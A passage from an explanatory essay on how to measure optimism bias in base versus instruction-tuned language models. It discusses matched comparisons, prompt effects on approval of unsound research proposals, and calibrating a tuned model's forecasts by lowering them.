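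The gap might also shrink after both models have trained on an unrelated forecasting task, such as predicting whether trains arrive on time. If the gap disappeared after training on equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, one model had probably been unfamiliar with this kind of task. If it disappeared only after training on the charities' own cases, the researcher would learn nothing about the original bias, because such training removes it.

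A study may also find no gap between base and tuned models. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize flawed research proposals. With a standard prompt, 12 models approved an average of 74% of the proposals that reviewers had scored as unsound. The base and tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B behaved similarly with that prompt, so Ho and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning alone doesn't explain the optimism.

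That is reasonable evidence that a base model can be optimistic too, but it comes from one matched pair, and the test compares the models with reviewers' judgments instead of outcomes. The base model's training data may also have included instructions and replies. Approval also depends heavily on the prompt. When instructed to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, the 12 models approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but their approval of the sound ones fell from 92% to 36%. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 75% to zero. A finding of no gap would be more convincing if it held with both prompts and its margin of error were small enough to rule out a gap that matters.

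### Which gap matters to users?

A developer could object that the matched comparison is artificial and that the native gap of 0.19 is the one that matters. People who ask a chatbot what will happen if they withhold their rent use a tuned model in its chat template, and they read a written answer, not a case log or a token probability. For them, the forecast is 0.66, and it makes no difference whether the extra optimism comes from the weights or the format.

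The objection is right about deployment, where the question is how well a complete system works. Sadjoli and colleagues similarly distinguish testing a model with a fixed prompt from testing an application, where the prompt is one of the parts a developer can improve. But for deployment, the tuned system's own signed bias, +0.21, is a better measure than the native gap because it is what affects users. Measuring it doesn't require a base model, which is relevant only if someone is considering using one.

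The tuned model might even be the better one to deploy. If the developer lowers all of its forecasts by 21 percentage points, the calibration error in the earlier example disappears and the Brier score falls from 0.2516 to 0.2075, below the base model's 0.2254. The developer would need to test this correction on new cases, since the right adjustment for rent disputes may be wrong for career changes.

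The native gap can't show whether tuning changed the model's knowledge, meaning what its weights predict. In the invented results, moving the tuned model from the chat template to the case log and reading its token probabilities cuts its signed bias from 21 points to 7 without changing the weights. A developer who blamed the weights for the whole gap might retrain the model to remove an error that comes mostly from the prompt and the readout.
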